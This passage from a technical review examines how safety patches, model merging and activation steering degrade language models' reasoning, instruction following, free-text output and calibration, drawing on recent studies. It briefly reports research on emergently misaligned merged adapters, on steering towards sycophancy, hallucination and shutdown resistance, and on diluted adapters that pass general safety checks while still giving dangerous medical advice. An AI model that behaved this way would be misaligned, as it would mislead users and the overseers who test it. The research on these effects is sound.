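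Refusal changes differently, because a model that needs a safety patch is far from its best at refusing. Its refusal loss falls steeply along the patch, so the benefit at first grows in proportion to the patch strength λ, while the damage to well-trained abilities grows with λ². Halving λ halves the benefit but cuts the damage to a quarter. A weak patch can therefore seem to do almost no damage, even in a model where refusal and arithmetic share every weight.

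Suppose a patch has a slope of 0.01 for both general knowledge and following formatting instructions, but a curvature of 0.04 for knowledge and 0.8 for formatting. The loss then rises by 0.01λ + 0.02λ² for knowledge and by 0.01λ + 0.4λ² for formatting.

| λ | Rise in knowledge loss | Rise in formatting loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 1.620 |

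When λ rises from 0.5 to 1, the formatting damage grows by a factor of 3.9. The knowledge damage only triples, because more of it comes from the slope. A rise of x in loss multiplies perplexity by eˣ. At λ = 1, perplexity therefore increases by 3% on knowledge and by 51% on formatting, so a researcher who tested only knowledge would conclude that the patch is harmless.

The slope can also be negative for an ability that fine-tuning has damaged, such as instruction following in a Llama model, which merging restored. With a slope of −0.1 and a curvature of 0.8, the patch improves the ability when λ is below 0.25 and harms it when λ is above that.

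The expansion is a local approximation that ignores terms in λ³ and above. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) found that, for small training steps, a second-order formula predicted almost perfectly how much the order of two updates matters, with a median ratio of 1.002 between measurement and prediction. But the effects of whole task vectors on the activations were additive in all the models only at strengths up to about 0.3. RESTA patches use strengths of 0.5 to 1, so many real patches may be too strong for the expansion to give reliable numbers, although the strengths may not be directly comparable because safety vectors differ in length from the vectors in that experiment.

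The curvature of the loss varies greatly between directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a random change of length η to a model with n weights raises the loss on average by η²/(2n) times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Suppose a model has a million weights, and the loss on some ability has a curvature of 100 in ten directions and 0 in the rest. A random change of length 1 raises that loss by 0.0005 on average, while a change of the same length along one of the ten sharp directions raises it by 50. This fits the random-vector control that Ilharco and colleagues ran on GPT-2.

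So a patch harms another ability if it points along directions that are sharp for that ability. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* estimates the damage in each layer from the average curvature, which is reasonable only if the weight change does not point strongly along the sharpest directions. *AdaRank* (2025) applies the full expansion to single components of a task vector, and explains their interference with other tasks by their size and their alignment with the gradient and the curvature.

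Springer and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which harmless fine-tuning damages safety. They estimated the curvature of safety from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated. They combined this curvature with the weight changes from fine-tuning to compute an overlap score. After full fine-tuning of two small models, the score separated most of the datasets that damaged safety badly from the benign ones. It didn't separate them after LoRA fine-tuning, which is a serious limitation here because many safety vectors come from LoRA.

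Springer and colleagues also argue that fine-tuning can damage safety even when it starts at right angles to the sensitive directions. As training continues, the curvature of the new task's loss bends the path towards them, and under the paper's assumptions the damage grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. Applying a patch moves the weights in a straight line, so this result does not describe how damage grows with patch strength. But the safety vector comes from training, and the path of that training could bend in the same way into directions that other abilities need.

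### Whether safety and skills share directions

Several patching methods assume that researchers can find the directions that belong to safety by comparing an aligned model with its unaligned base. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's and rank the directions of the difference by importance.
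2. Fine-tune the aligned model on mathematics, on harmful answers, or on a mixture of the two.
3. Keep only the part of the new weight change that lies along the leading directions, and discard the rest.
4. Compare the result with the same procedure using random directions.

If the leading directions belonged to safety, they should carry more of the harmful training than of the mathematics. Instead, they strengthened both. These are the results for a small Qwen model fine-tuned on the mixture:

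| Part of the weight change kept | Accuracy on GSM8K | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| Half of all directions, chosen at random | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Leading half of the alignment directions | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| All | 0.60 | 2.16 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions are simply those along which any training has a large effect. The pattern is weaker in the largest Qwen model. There, the leading and random halves gave the same accuracy (0.75), but the leading half still gave more harmful answers (1.60 against 1.48).

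They also tried removing the leading directions from the mixed update, hoping to delete the harmful part. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Compared with removing random directions, removing the leading ones reduced accuracy more and made the model no safer, which is a problem for any patch that filters updates in this way.

A further test measured how much pairs of weight changes overlap. Let Q₁ and Q₂ hold the leading output directions of two changes, with k₁ and k₂ directions in each. The overlap is

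‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

which is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one set contains the other. All pairs overlapped more than chance would predict. In models trained specifically for safety, the safety change overlapped more with later training on mathematics than with later training on harmful answers. This is the most direct evidence that safety and ordinary skills use the same directions.

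However, the measure compares only the output directions of the weight changes. Suppose one change is uaᵀ and another is ubᵀ, where a and b are perpendicular. Both write to the output direction u, so their overlap is 1. But the first affects the output only for inputs with a component along a, and the second only for inputs with a component along b. A safety change could therefore share all its output directions with a mathematics change and still have no effect on mathematics problems.

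The experiments also do not directly test the filter in *LSSF*, which finds its directions from the model's outputs on harmful prompts rather than from weight differences. In a separate experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues found that activations from two sets of harmful prompts were not always more similar to each other than to activations from mathematics problems. This makes a distinct safety region in the activations less likely, but activations can overlap heavily and still contain a narrow direction that controls refusal.

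*Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that projecting a user's LoRA update onto the subspace of a safety adapter removed almost all of the task update and lowered task accuracy. The task and safety updates must therefore have been nearly perpendicular, so the drop in accuracy is not evidence of entanglement.

That does not rule out interference either, because in the loss expansion the damage to a skill depends on the curvature of that skill's loss along the patch, not on the angle between the patch and the skill's task vector.

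Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety. This suggests that safety depends on a small part of the model, but many other abilities may depend on the same part. Springer and colleagues measured curvature only on safe answers, so their results cannot show whether mathematics or instruction following is sensitive to the same directions.

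### What merging does to untrained behaviors

Fine-tuning often produces behaviors that nobody trained for. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied whether these by-products survive merging as well as the behaviors that were the target of training. They merged LoRA adapters (trained LoRA updates stored separately from the model) according to the formula

ΔW = (1 − λ)ΔW₁ + λΔW₂

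where λ is the share of the second adapter. Most of the experiments used adapters trained on a narrow kind of bad advice, either medical or financial. Models with these adapters also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, a by-product known as emergent misalignment. The results depended on what the two adapters had in common:

- **Both adapters have the by-product.** Merging the medical and financial adapters preserved 83–96% of the broad misalignment at every mixture tested, in both a Qwen and a Llama model. An equal mixture with a harmless adapter preserved only about 1%.
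- **Neither adapter has much of it.** Two adapters trained to interpret another model's activations were poor at extracting a secret word that the other model was hiding, with at most 9.5% accuracy. An adapter trained on both of their tasks reached 23.7%, but no merge of the two exceeded 12.6%.
- **Only one adapter has it.** The by-product usually faded faster than the trained behavior. With 40% of a harmless adapter mixed in, the Qwen model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its bad medical advice.

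The faster decay was statistically significant in 22 of 28 comparisons, and none showed a significant difference in the other direction. When Zhou and Rodolà kept only a random subset of an adapter's weight changes, the trained behavior survived better than the by-product in all 30 comparisons. This suggests that the decay rates differ because training directly for a behavior stores it redundantly, so it can survive losing some of the weight changes that support it.

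More elaborate merging rules did not help. TIES is meant to reduce interference by dropping small weight changes and settling disagreements over whether a weight should rise or fall. But with 10% of a harmless adapter mixed in, a plain merge preserved 85% of both the broad misalignment and the bad medical advice in the Qwen model, while TIES preserved 48% and 66%, respectively.

These results complicate safety tests. After someone dilutes a suspicious adapter, the model might answer general questions safely but still give dangerous medical advice.

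If the same pattern holds for ordinary abilities, blending a fine-tuned model with its aligned original would weaken useful by-products of the fine-tuning before it noticeably lowered the benchmark score for the trained skill. This is an inference, because Zhou and Rodolà studied only misalignment and an auditing skill. They also merged only LoRA adapters and didn't change the base weights, which provide most of a model's general abilities. The dilution results are also less relevant to RESTA, which adds a safety vector without shrinking the fine-tuning update.

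### When merged models collapse

Some merges fail outright. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged two Qwen models with 7 billion weights, one specialised in mathematics and the other in code. They rescaled the two task vectors to the same length, averaged them and added half of the average to the base model.

| Test | Mathematics model | Code model | Merged model |
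|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 84.4 | 81.8 | 22.0 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 34.1 | 59.8 | 13.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 60.2 | 69.5 | 55.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 49.2 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47.9 | 49.8 | 50.0 |

The merged model lost most of its ability in the two subjects its parents specialised in, but its ARC-Challenge score barely fell. Its TruthfulQA score was slightly higher than either parent's.

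Perplexity rose from 8.6 for the base model to about 460,000 at full strength. Average accuracy on six tests was 68.0 for the base model, 49.5 at half strength and 28.8 at full strength, so doubling the strength only about doubled the drop in accuracy. The expected quadrupling applies to the loss function at small strengths. Accuracy cannot keep falling in the same way, because even a broken model gets some multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

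Across 22 merges, seven were destructive and 15 were harmless, with nothing in between. Lee and colleagues tried to predict the outcome from the weights alone, using the score

c√(I/K)

where c is the strength, K is the number of merged models and I is the average variance of their task vectors at each weight. For example, if two models change a weight by +3 and −1, the variance at that weight is 4. A fixed threshold on this score caught five of the seven destructive merges and raised no false alarms. The team also predicted 14 of the outcomes before testing the merges, and got 12 right. The two failures were destructive merges with low scores, including one between a code model and its own instruction-tuned version.

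Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found that collapse depended much more on the choice of tasks than on the merging method. They made 25 random groups of eight LoRA models. At least one task lost more than 30% of its performance in two thirds of the groups, and every task stayed within 10% in only one. Replacing the worst-affected task in one group with a more compatible one reduced the largest loss from 70.8% to less than 20%.

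The best predictor was the difference between the models' last-layer activations on the same inputs. The theoretical reason is that if two models' activations are a distance Δ apart, any merged model's activations must be at least Δ/2 from those of at least one of them. A large gap therefore forces a large change from at least one of the original models, although a change in activations does not always mean a loss of ability.

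Cao and colleagues found that measures of conflict between the weights, such as the share of weights that two task vectors push in opposite directions, did not significantly predict the losses. These measures were ratios and angles, which ignore the overall size of the changes. Lee and colleagues did predict collapse from the weights. In their merges, the total size of the task vectors predicted collapse about as well as their variance did, while measures of conflicting signs were correlated with collapse in the opposite direction from the one expected. Both results fit the loss expansion, in which the damage depends on the length of the patch and the curvature along it.

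None of these merges was a safety patch, and Lee and colleagues did not measure safety. A safety vector learned from a few hundred examples is probably much shorter than the task vector of a model trained on billions of tokens, so a complete collapse is unlikely when the vector is applied at normal strength. Longer or more aggressive safety training would make one more likely. When Lee and colleagues trained a Japanese model and a biomedical model on a billion tokens each, merging them did no harm. After up to another billion tokens of training at five times the learning rate, the merged model scored 20.3 points below the base model.

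The same team's repair method, PRISM, averages the task vectors, deletes the small entries and shrinks the rest. It raised the average score of the mathematics and code merge from 49.5 to 67.8, but largely by undoing the merge. The repaired update was 2.2% as long as the plain average, and shrinking the plain average to that length gave 68.1. PRISM did better on code, scoring 65.9% on HumanEval in a separate evaluation, compared with 62.2% for the shrunken average and 62.8% for the base model.

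### Where the two views make different predictions

The loss expansion applies to every patch, so damage that grows with the square of a patch's strength does not by itself prove entanglement. A badly made safety vector would cause such growth even if safety were separable. If safety is separable, the loss on other abilities should have almost no curvature along the direction of a well-filtered patch, and the damage should stay near zero well beyond the strength needed to restore refusals. If safety is entangled, the damage from even the best patches should roughly quadruple with each doubling of strength while the patch is small. Distinguishing the two cases requires tests at several strengths, using a measure sensitive to small changes, such as loss or perplexity.

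Developers choose patch strengths and filters partly by checking that scores on familiar benchmarks hold up. This protects the abilities those benchmarks measure, whether or not safety is entangled with them. Calibration, handling of long contexts and performance in other languages don't get this protection. They should hold up about as well as the benchmarked abilities if safety is separable, but suffer more on average if it is entangled, because nobody has selected patches that spare them.

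If impurities in the safety vector cause the damage to other abilities, better filtering should bring that damage close to zero for all of them. If weights shared with safety cause it, filtering should eventually stop helping, or protect one ability at the expense of another. A fair test must compare patches with the same refusal rate, because weaker patches do less damage. The LoRA experiment in *LSSF* meets this condition, and its filtered patch avoided the large losses of the unfiltered one. This is strong evidence that safety can be separated from other abilities, though only for the abilities tested.

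## Multi-step reasoning and instruction following

In several experiments with steering and merging, models kept their MMLU scores but became noticeably worse at arithmetic. Checking a few headline benchmarks therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has kept its other abilities, even closely related ones such as solving word problems and following formatting instructions.

One likely reason is that an MMLU question requires a single choice, while a word problem requires a chain of correct steps. Suppose a model gets each step of an eight-step solution right 98% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the answer. It then solves 0.98⁸, or 85%, of the problems. If a patch lowers the success rate per step to 97%, the model solves only 78%. Real models sometimes correct their mistakes, so the actual loss may be smaller.

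### Steering within a fixed budget

The most direct test of headline benchmarks as a safeguard uses activation steering. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) set a limit on how many points a steered model could lose on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, then checked what happened to other abilities. The experiment covered four models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Raj steered each one towards and away from seven behaviors, including refusal, sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to being shut down, which gives 56 combinations. The procedure for each was:

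1. Make a steering vector by contrasting answers that show the behavior with answers that show its opposite.
2. Choose the layer where the vector changes the behavior most, without looking at other abilities.
3. Try strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and keep the one that changes the behavior most while staying within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 points on all three benchmarks. If none does, leave the model unsteered.
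4. Freeze the choice and test it again on new questions.

A setting survived the last step if it still changed the behavior and still kept all three benchmarks within the budget.

| Budget | Combinations steered | Survived on new questions | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behavior, so nearly all the failures came from the benchmarks. The 15 settings did not necessarily cause real damage, because Raj applied the budget to the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval, which is a very strict rule when the budget is small. Suppose steering changes 5% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The true loss is zero, but the interval extends about 1.1 points on either side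 of the measured change. The steered model then passes only if it scores slightly better than the original by luck, which happens less than half the time. Raj acknowledges that this uncertainty may explain some of the failures.

The benchmark closest to its limit also varied by model. It was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the other three, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have accepted some settings that exceeded the limit on another benchmark.

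Raj then evaluated the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on two tests that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.24 points, more than three times the loss that the budget allowed on any protected benchmark, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%.

The GSM8K result is less certain than it looks, because Raj used only 64 problems, each worth 1.6 points. If steering changes the outcome on 13 of them, the confidence interval extends about 11 points on either side, so a test of this size can easily miss a real ten-point drop. Only 14 of the 56 conditions had an interval entirely below zero. The average over all 56 is more precise than any single result, but every condition used the same 64 problems, so an unrepresentative selection would distort them all. A few severe failures may also account for much of the average loss. In Llama 3.1, the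 correlation between steering strength and GSM8K loss was 0.82 for the raw values but 0.49 for their ranks, and a few very large losses at high strengths would produce this gap.

Perplexity is a clearer measure, since Raj computed it on 32,768 tokens per model. To compare steering strengths across models, Raj divided the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activations at that layer. This relative strength had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the loss on Wikipedia text. Steering that passed the benchmark test therefore still made the models worse at predicting text, and stronger steering tended to make them worse by a larger amount.

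It is unclear whether the steering directions themselves caused the damage. Raj tried random vectors of the same length, and they had almost no effect on the target behaviors, whereas the real vectors moved them by an average of 12.4 percentage points. But Raj did not measure GSM8K scores for the random vectors, so it is unknown whether refusal or sycophancy shares a direction with arithmetic, or whether any vector of that length would have done the same harm. SteerScope, a separate test suite, also tests for side effects of steering, but Raj's experiment is unusual in fixing each setting before retesting it.

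### Merging a reasoning model with a safety model

In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged the weights of two models descended from Qwen2.5-14B, one trained to write long chains of reasoning and the other trained to refuse harmful requests. They compared a linear merge, which averages the two sets of weights, with their own more selective method, also called ReasonAny.

| Test | Safety model | Reasoning model | Linear merge | ReasonAny merge |
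|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 78.73 | 73.28 | 77.63 | 78.86 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 92.21 | 88.41 | 91.97 | 92.52 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 75.74 | 86.43 | 50.57 | 85.44 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 76.60 | 92.40 | 80.80 | 83.20 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 20.00 | 63.33 | 13.33 | 46.67 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 27.31 | 48.15 | 13.33 | 44.35 |
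| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.39 | 57.10 | 35.61 | 57.50 |
| Harmfulness score (lower is better) | 1.10 | 1.66 | 1.27 | 1.10 |

The linear merge scored 25 points below its weaker parent on GSM8K, and below both parents on AIME, LiveCodeBench and GPQA. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, however, it scored within about a point of the safety model and above the reasoning model. MMLU's multiple-choice format is not the only reason it did not reveal the loss, because GPQA is multiple-choice too. A model can answer many MMLU questions from memory, while GPQA questions usually require some working out.

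The GSM8K figure probably overstates the damage to arithmetic. The linear merge solved 80.8% of the competition problems in MATH-500, so it should be able to solve the much easier grade-school word problems in GSM8K. Some of the lost points may come from answers that were in the wrong format or too long, which would still be a problem for users but not a loss of arithmetic ability.

A linear merge also differs from adding a safety vector. With equal shares, it gives

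θ_merged = θ_base + ½τ_reasoning + ½τ_safety

so it halves the reasoning update as well as adding half of the safety update. The low scores could come from this dilution, from interference between the updates, or from both. RESTA avoids the dilution, but merges of a fine-tuned model with its aligned original do not.

ReasonAny avoids dilution by choosing which weights to change. It runs each of the two parent models on 100 examples of its specialty and measures the gradient of the loss at every weight. It keeps the safety update for the 5% of weights with the largest gradients and the reasoning update for the 5% with the smallest. It drops any weight that appears in both sets and adds the remaining changes to the base model at full strength.

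The merged model was as safe as the safety model on the harmfulness score and kept 98.9% of the reasoning model's GSM8K score. This is good evidence that a model can be made safe and keep much of its reasoning ability without further training. But the merged model kept less of that ability on harder problems. It scored 9.2 points lower than the reasoning model on MATH-500 and solved 14 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with the reasoning model's 19. Testing only on GSM8K can therefore miss a loss of reasoning ability, because a strong model can get worse and still solve most grade-school problems.

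Yang and colleagues explain their results by proposing that reasoning is stored in weights with small gradients. As evidence, they added only the lowest-gradient tenth of the reasoning update to a 7-billion-weight base model, which then scored 83.18% on GSM8K. Adding the highest-gradient tenth instead made the model collapse. A simpler explanation is that changes to low-gradient weights disturb a model least, and that the base model could already solve many of these problems. The 14B results are safer to rely on than the 7B results, which have a data problem: a safety merge and a biomedical merge have identical scores on several tests, including 50.42% on GSM8K for both linear merges.

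Merges of models trained on human preferences show a milder version of the same pattern. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained five versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct for different mixtures of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and merged them in a dozen ways. One method, DELLA-Ties, raised the average harmlessness score from 76.4 to 83.1 and the MMLU score from 59.97% to 61.56%, but lowered the GSM8K score from 46.17% to 40.71%.

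Safety training probably did not cause this loss. The version trained only for harmlessness scored 46.10% on GSM8K, almost the same as the original model. The version trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness scored only 41.77%, so some of the merged model's loss came from that version, but it still scored lower than all five of the models it combined. RESM, the merging method the paper proposes, kept the GSM8K score at 45.00% and achieved an average harmlessness score of 82.3. As with LSSF's filter, a better choice of what to add removed most of the side effect with little loss of safety.

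### Following instructions

IFEval results for actual safety patches are few and contradictory. RESTA barely changed the score of one Qwen model but seriously lowered that of a smaller Llama model, while the filtered patch in *LSSF* did not lower the score. A good result for one model and patch therefore does not reliably predict the result for another. Nobody appears to have published a score for a safety patch on IFBench, a newer test that uses less familiar kinds of instructions.

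Leaving out IFBench matters because a merging experiment suggests that IFBench can reveal losses that IFEval understates. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in four stages: mathematics, web search, online shopping tasks and instruction following. They saved the weights after each stage and averaged the four sets.

| Test | Before the instruction stage | After it | Average of all four stages |
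|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 41.3 | 84.8 | 74.6 |
| IFBench | 19.3 | 30.8 | 20.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected MMLU) | 67.3 | 79.5 | 80.3 |

The MMLU-Redux score rose slightly after merging, while scores on both instruction tests fell by more than ten points. Some loss was inevitable because three of the four sets of weights come from before the instruction stage. The merged model kept about three quarters of that stage's improvement on IFEval but only 6% of its improvement on IFBench.

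Wang and colleagues treat IFEval as a test of what the last stage trained and IFBench as a test of whether that training generalizes. The result resembles Zhou and Rodolà's finding on emergent misalignment, where merging weakened an untrained by-product faster than the trained behavior, except that here the by-product is useful. A developer who merges an aligned model into a fine-tuned one and checks only IFEval might get a model that still follows word limits but has lost the broader skill of following unusual requests. This pattern isn't established, because the evidence comes from a single merge and the two tests differ in difficulty, but it is a reason to run both tests.

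The same team also built a version that trains separate LoRA adapters for the skills and uses a router to choose among them for each task. This version scored 85.0 on IFEval and 29.1 on IFBench. It required additional training, so the comparison with a simple average is not entirely fair, but the scores suggest that much of the loss came from combining the weights.

### The cost of retraining

Damage to reasoning is an argument against patches only if the alternative does less damage. The usual alternative is to train the model further on safety examples. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 examples for five passes. They compared two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning about how to respond.

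| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |

Average accuracy fell by 7.09 points with SafeChain and by 30.91 points with DirectRefusal, which left the model worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. Huang and colleagues call this loss the safety tax. However, SafeChain also improved safety less than DirectRefusal did. After SafeChain, the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions, so its smaller loss does not prove that long reasoning examples preserve more accuracy at the same level of safety.

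A model can also lose reasoning ability without becoming safer, although the word "tax" implies a trade-off. When the team trained another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell from 49.49% to 41.41%, while its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. Some of the loss in the other models may likewise come from training on unsuitable text rather than from learning to refuse.

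A third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, lost only 1.01 points on GPQA after SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because the SafeChain examples, written by a larger DeepSeek model, resembled text that the smaller model already produced. But the smaller model's harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so it also learned less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly argues that safety examples written by people or by other models make the trade-off worse, and proposes rewriting the examples to match the style of the model in training.

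These losses apply directly to safety vectors, one kind of patch. The difference in weights between s1.1-32B and its DirectRefusal version is a safety vector, and adding it to s1.1-32B at full strength (λ = 1) would cause the same 30.91-point loss. A lower strength or a filter might preserve more of the reasoning, but Huang and colleagues tested only the full change. The TRACE patch was also trained on a fixed refusal but avoided such losses, probably because its training included ordinary tasks.

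Later methods of retraining have recovered most of the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier attempts as helpful but still leaving a slight decline. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning problems together and correct each update when the two goals conflict. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss and g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so if g_s·g_r is negative, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. In that case, the method replaces the safety gradient with

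g̃_s = g_s − (g_s·g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

For example, if g_r is (1, 0) and g_s is (−2, 3), the corrected gradient is (0, 3). The correction removes the part that would have harmed reasoning and keeps the rest of the safety step.

This correction removes only the slope term of the loss expansion and leaves the curvature term. Near the best weights for reasoning, the slope is already close to zero, so the correction removes little. Sun and colleagues therefore prove only that the remaining damage is limited. In practice the damage was small. In a 7B reasoning model, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average over five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge fell from 65.50 to 64.82. This test average rose slightly in the 1.5B and 14B models.

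Some individual scores changed more than the averages. The 7B model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.76% to 33.73%, and the 14B model lost 3.1 points on MMLU. The training also included mathematics and programming problems, which should have improved those abilities, so a stable score may still be lower than the same training would have produced without the safety part. Even so, the method made the model much safer than SafeChain did, with apparently much smaller losses in ability. Safety training therefore doesn't always cause losses as large as those Huang and colleagues measured, which makes their results a weak baseline for judging a safety patch today.

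### Failures in free text

Benchmarks that extract one letter or one number from an answer ignore the rest of the text. Raj also asked the steered models 24 open-ended questions for each of three behaviors, again with the settings that had met the 3-point budget. Even after Raj raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, Llama 3.1 failed to stop on seven of 24 questions when steered away from refusal, and on five of 24 when steered towards hallucination. The other three models always finished.

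Failures like these can be missing from the results. Raj discarded the 12 affected questions before another model judged the answers. This kept the comparisons matched, but the scores covered only questions on which every version of the model had finished. Raj reported the exclusions, but a study that dropped such questions without saying so would make its steering look better than it was.

The open answers also showed that a change in multiple-choice behavior may not carry over to conversation. On a scale from 0 to 4, steering away from sycophancy lowered the score from 2.29 for the unsteered models to 1.35, and steering towards it raised the score to 2.77. But steering towards refusal did not increase refusal, which went from 2.62 to 2.51. Steering either towards or away from hallucination raised its score slightly, from 1.86 to about 2.08. A developer who relied on the multiple-choice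 results could therefore accept worse arithmetic in exchange for a safety improvement that doesn't appear in conversation.

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights while the models summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. The steering vectors controlled topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading difficulty. At strengths above 2 in either direction, the summaries deteriorated in two stages. First, the models invented facts that fitted the steering. For example, a summary steered towards optimism might report good news that the article does not contain. At still higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the steering direction.

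The first stage is more dangerous for users because the text remains fluent and the errors are hard to notice without the original article. It was more common with sentiment than with reading difficulty, which affects wording more than content. The share of distinct word pairs in the output was the most sensitive measure of repetition at moderate strengths, and calculating it takes little compute for any patched model.

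Toxicity vectors did the most damage. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, quality dropped substantially at strengths above 1, before the text had become noticeably toxic, whereas sentiment steering did little harm up to 1.5. Braun and colleagues attribute the model's resistance to toxicity steering to its safety training. A safety patch normally steers away from toxicity, so it may meet less resistance. Larger models also stayed coherent at strengths that ruined the output of smaller ones, so results from 7B models may not hold for the largest systems.

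These free-text results all come from steering, but weight patches can fail in the same way. One of TRACE's control experiments produced endless repetition. That failure was easy to see because MMLU scores also collapsed, but Llama 3.1's endless answers came from settings that had passed the benchmark limits when Raj chose them.

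## Calibration

A patch can make a model more confident in its wrong answers without lowering its accuracy. People often use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check, so an overconfident model leads them to check too few.

### How researchers measure it

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Researchers usually measure confidence as the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer, such as option B in a multiple-choice question. They can also ask the model to state a percentage.

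The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into groups of similar confidence, often ten groups that each span ten percentage points, and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, accₘ is the share that are right, and confₘ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 60 of them are right. That group's gap is |0.60 − 0.90|, or 0.30. If the model also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 of those are right, the second group has no gap, and the ECE over all 200 answers is 0.15.

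Accuracy is 60% in both groups. A patch could raise the model's confidence in the second group from 60% to 90% without changing any answers. Accuracy would stay the same, but the expected calibration error (ECE) over all 200 answers would double from 0.15 to 0.30.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence isn't useful. For example, a model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Another model might be 90% confident in half its answers and 30% confident in the rest, and be right at exactly those rates. It also has 60% accuracy and an ECE of 0, but its confidence is more useful. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), captures this difference. Lower is better, and the first model scores 0.24 while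 the second scores 0.15.

Papers on model merging often use "calibration" in a sense unrelated to whether a model's confidence is justified. In *Error-Subspace Calibration for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2026), it means correcting a merged model, using 64 sample inputs per task, so that it does its tasks better. The "magnitude calibration" in *MAGIC* (2025) is also meant to raise task scores.

### Instruction tuning and overconfidence

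*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on weight changes and calibration. It compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the instruction-tuned versions that their developers released for chat. The main comparison covers seven pairs of models with 1 to 27 billion weights, from Google's Gemma-3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families. It uses MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test with up to ten options per question.

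| Model | Base accuracy | Instruction-tuned accuracy | Base ECE | Instruction-tuned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Instruction tuning changed accuracy by at most three points in each of the seven pairs. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose at least fivefold in all of them because the models became more confident. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%, although the models answered about as many questions correctly as before.

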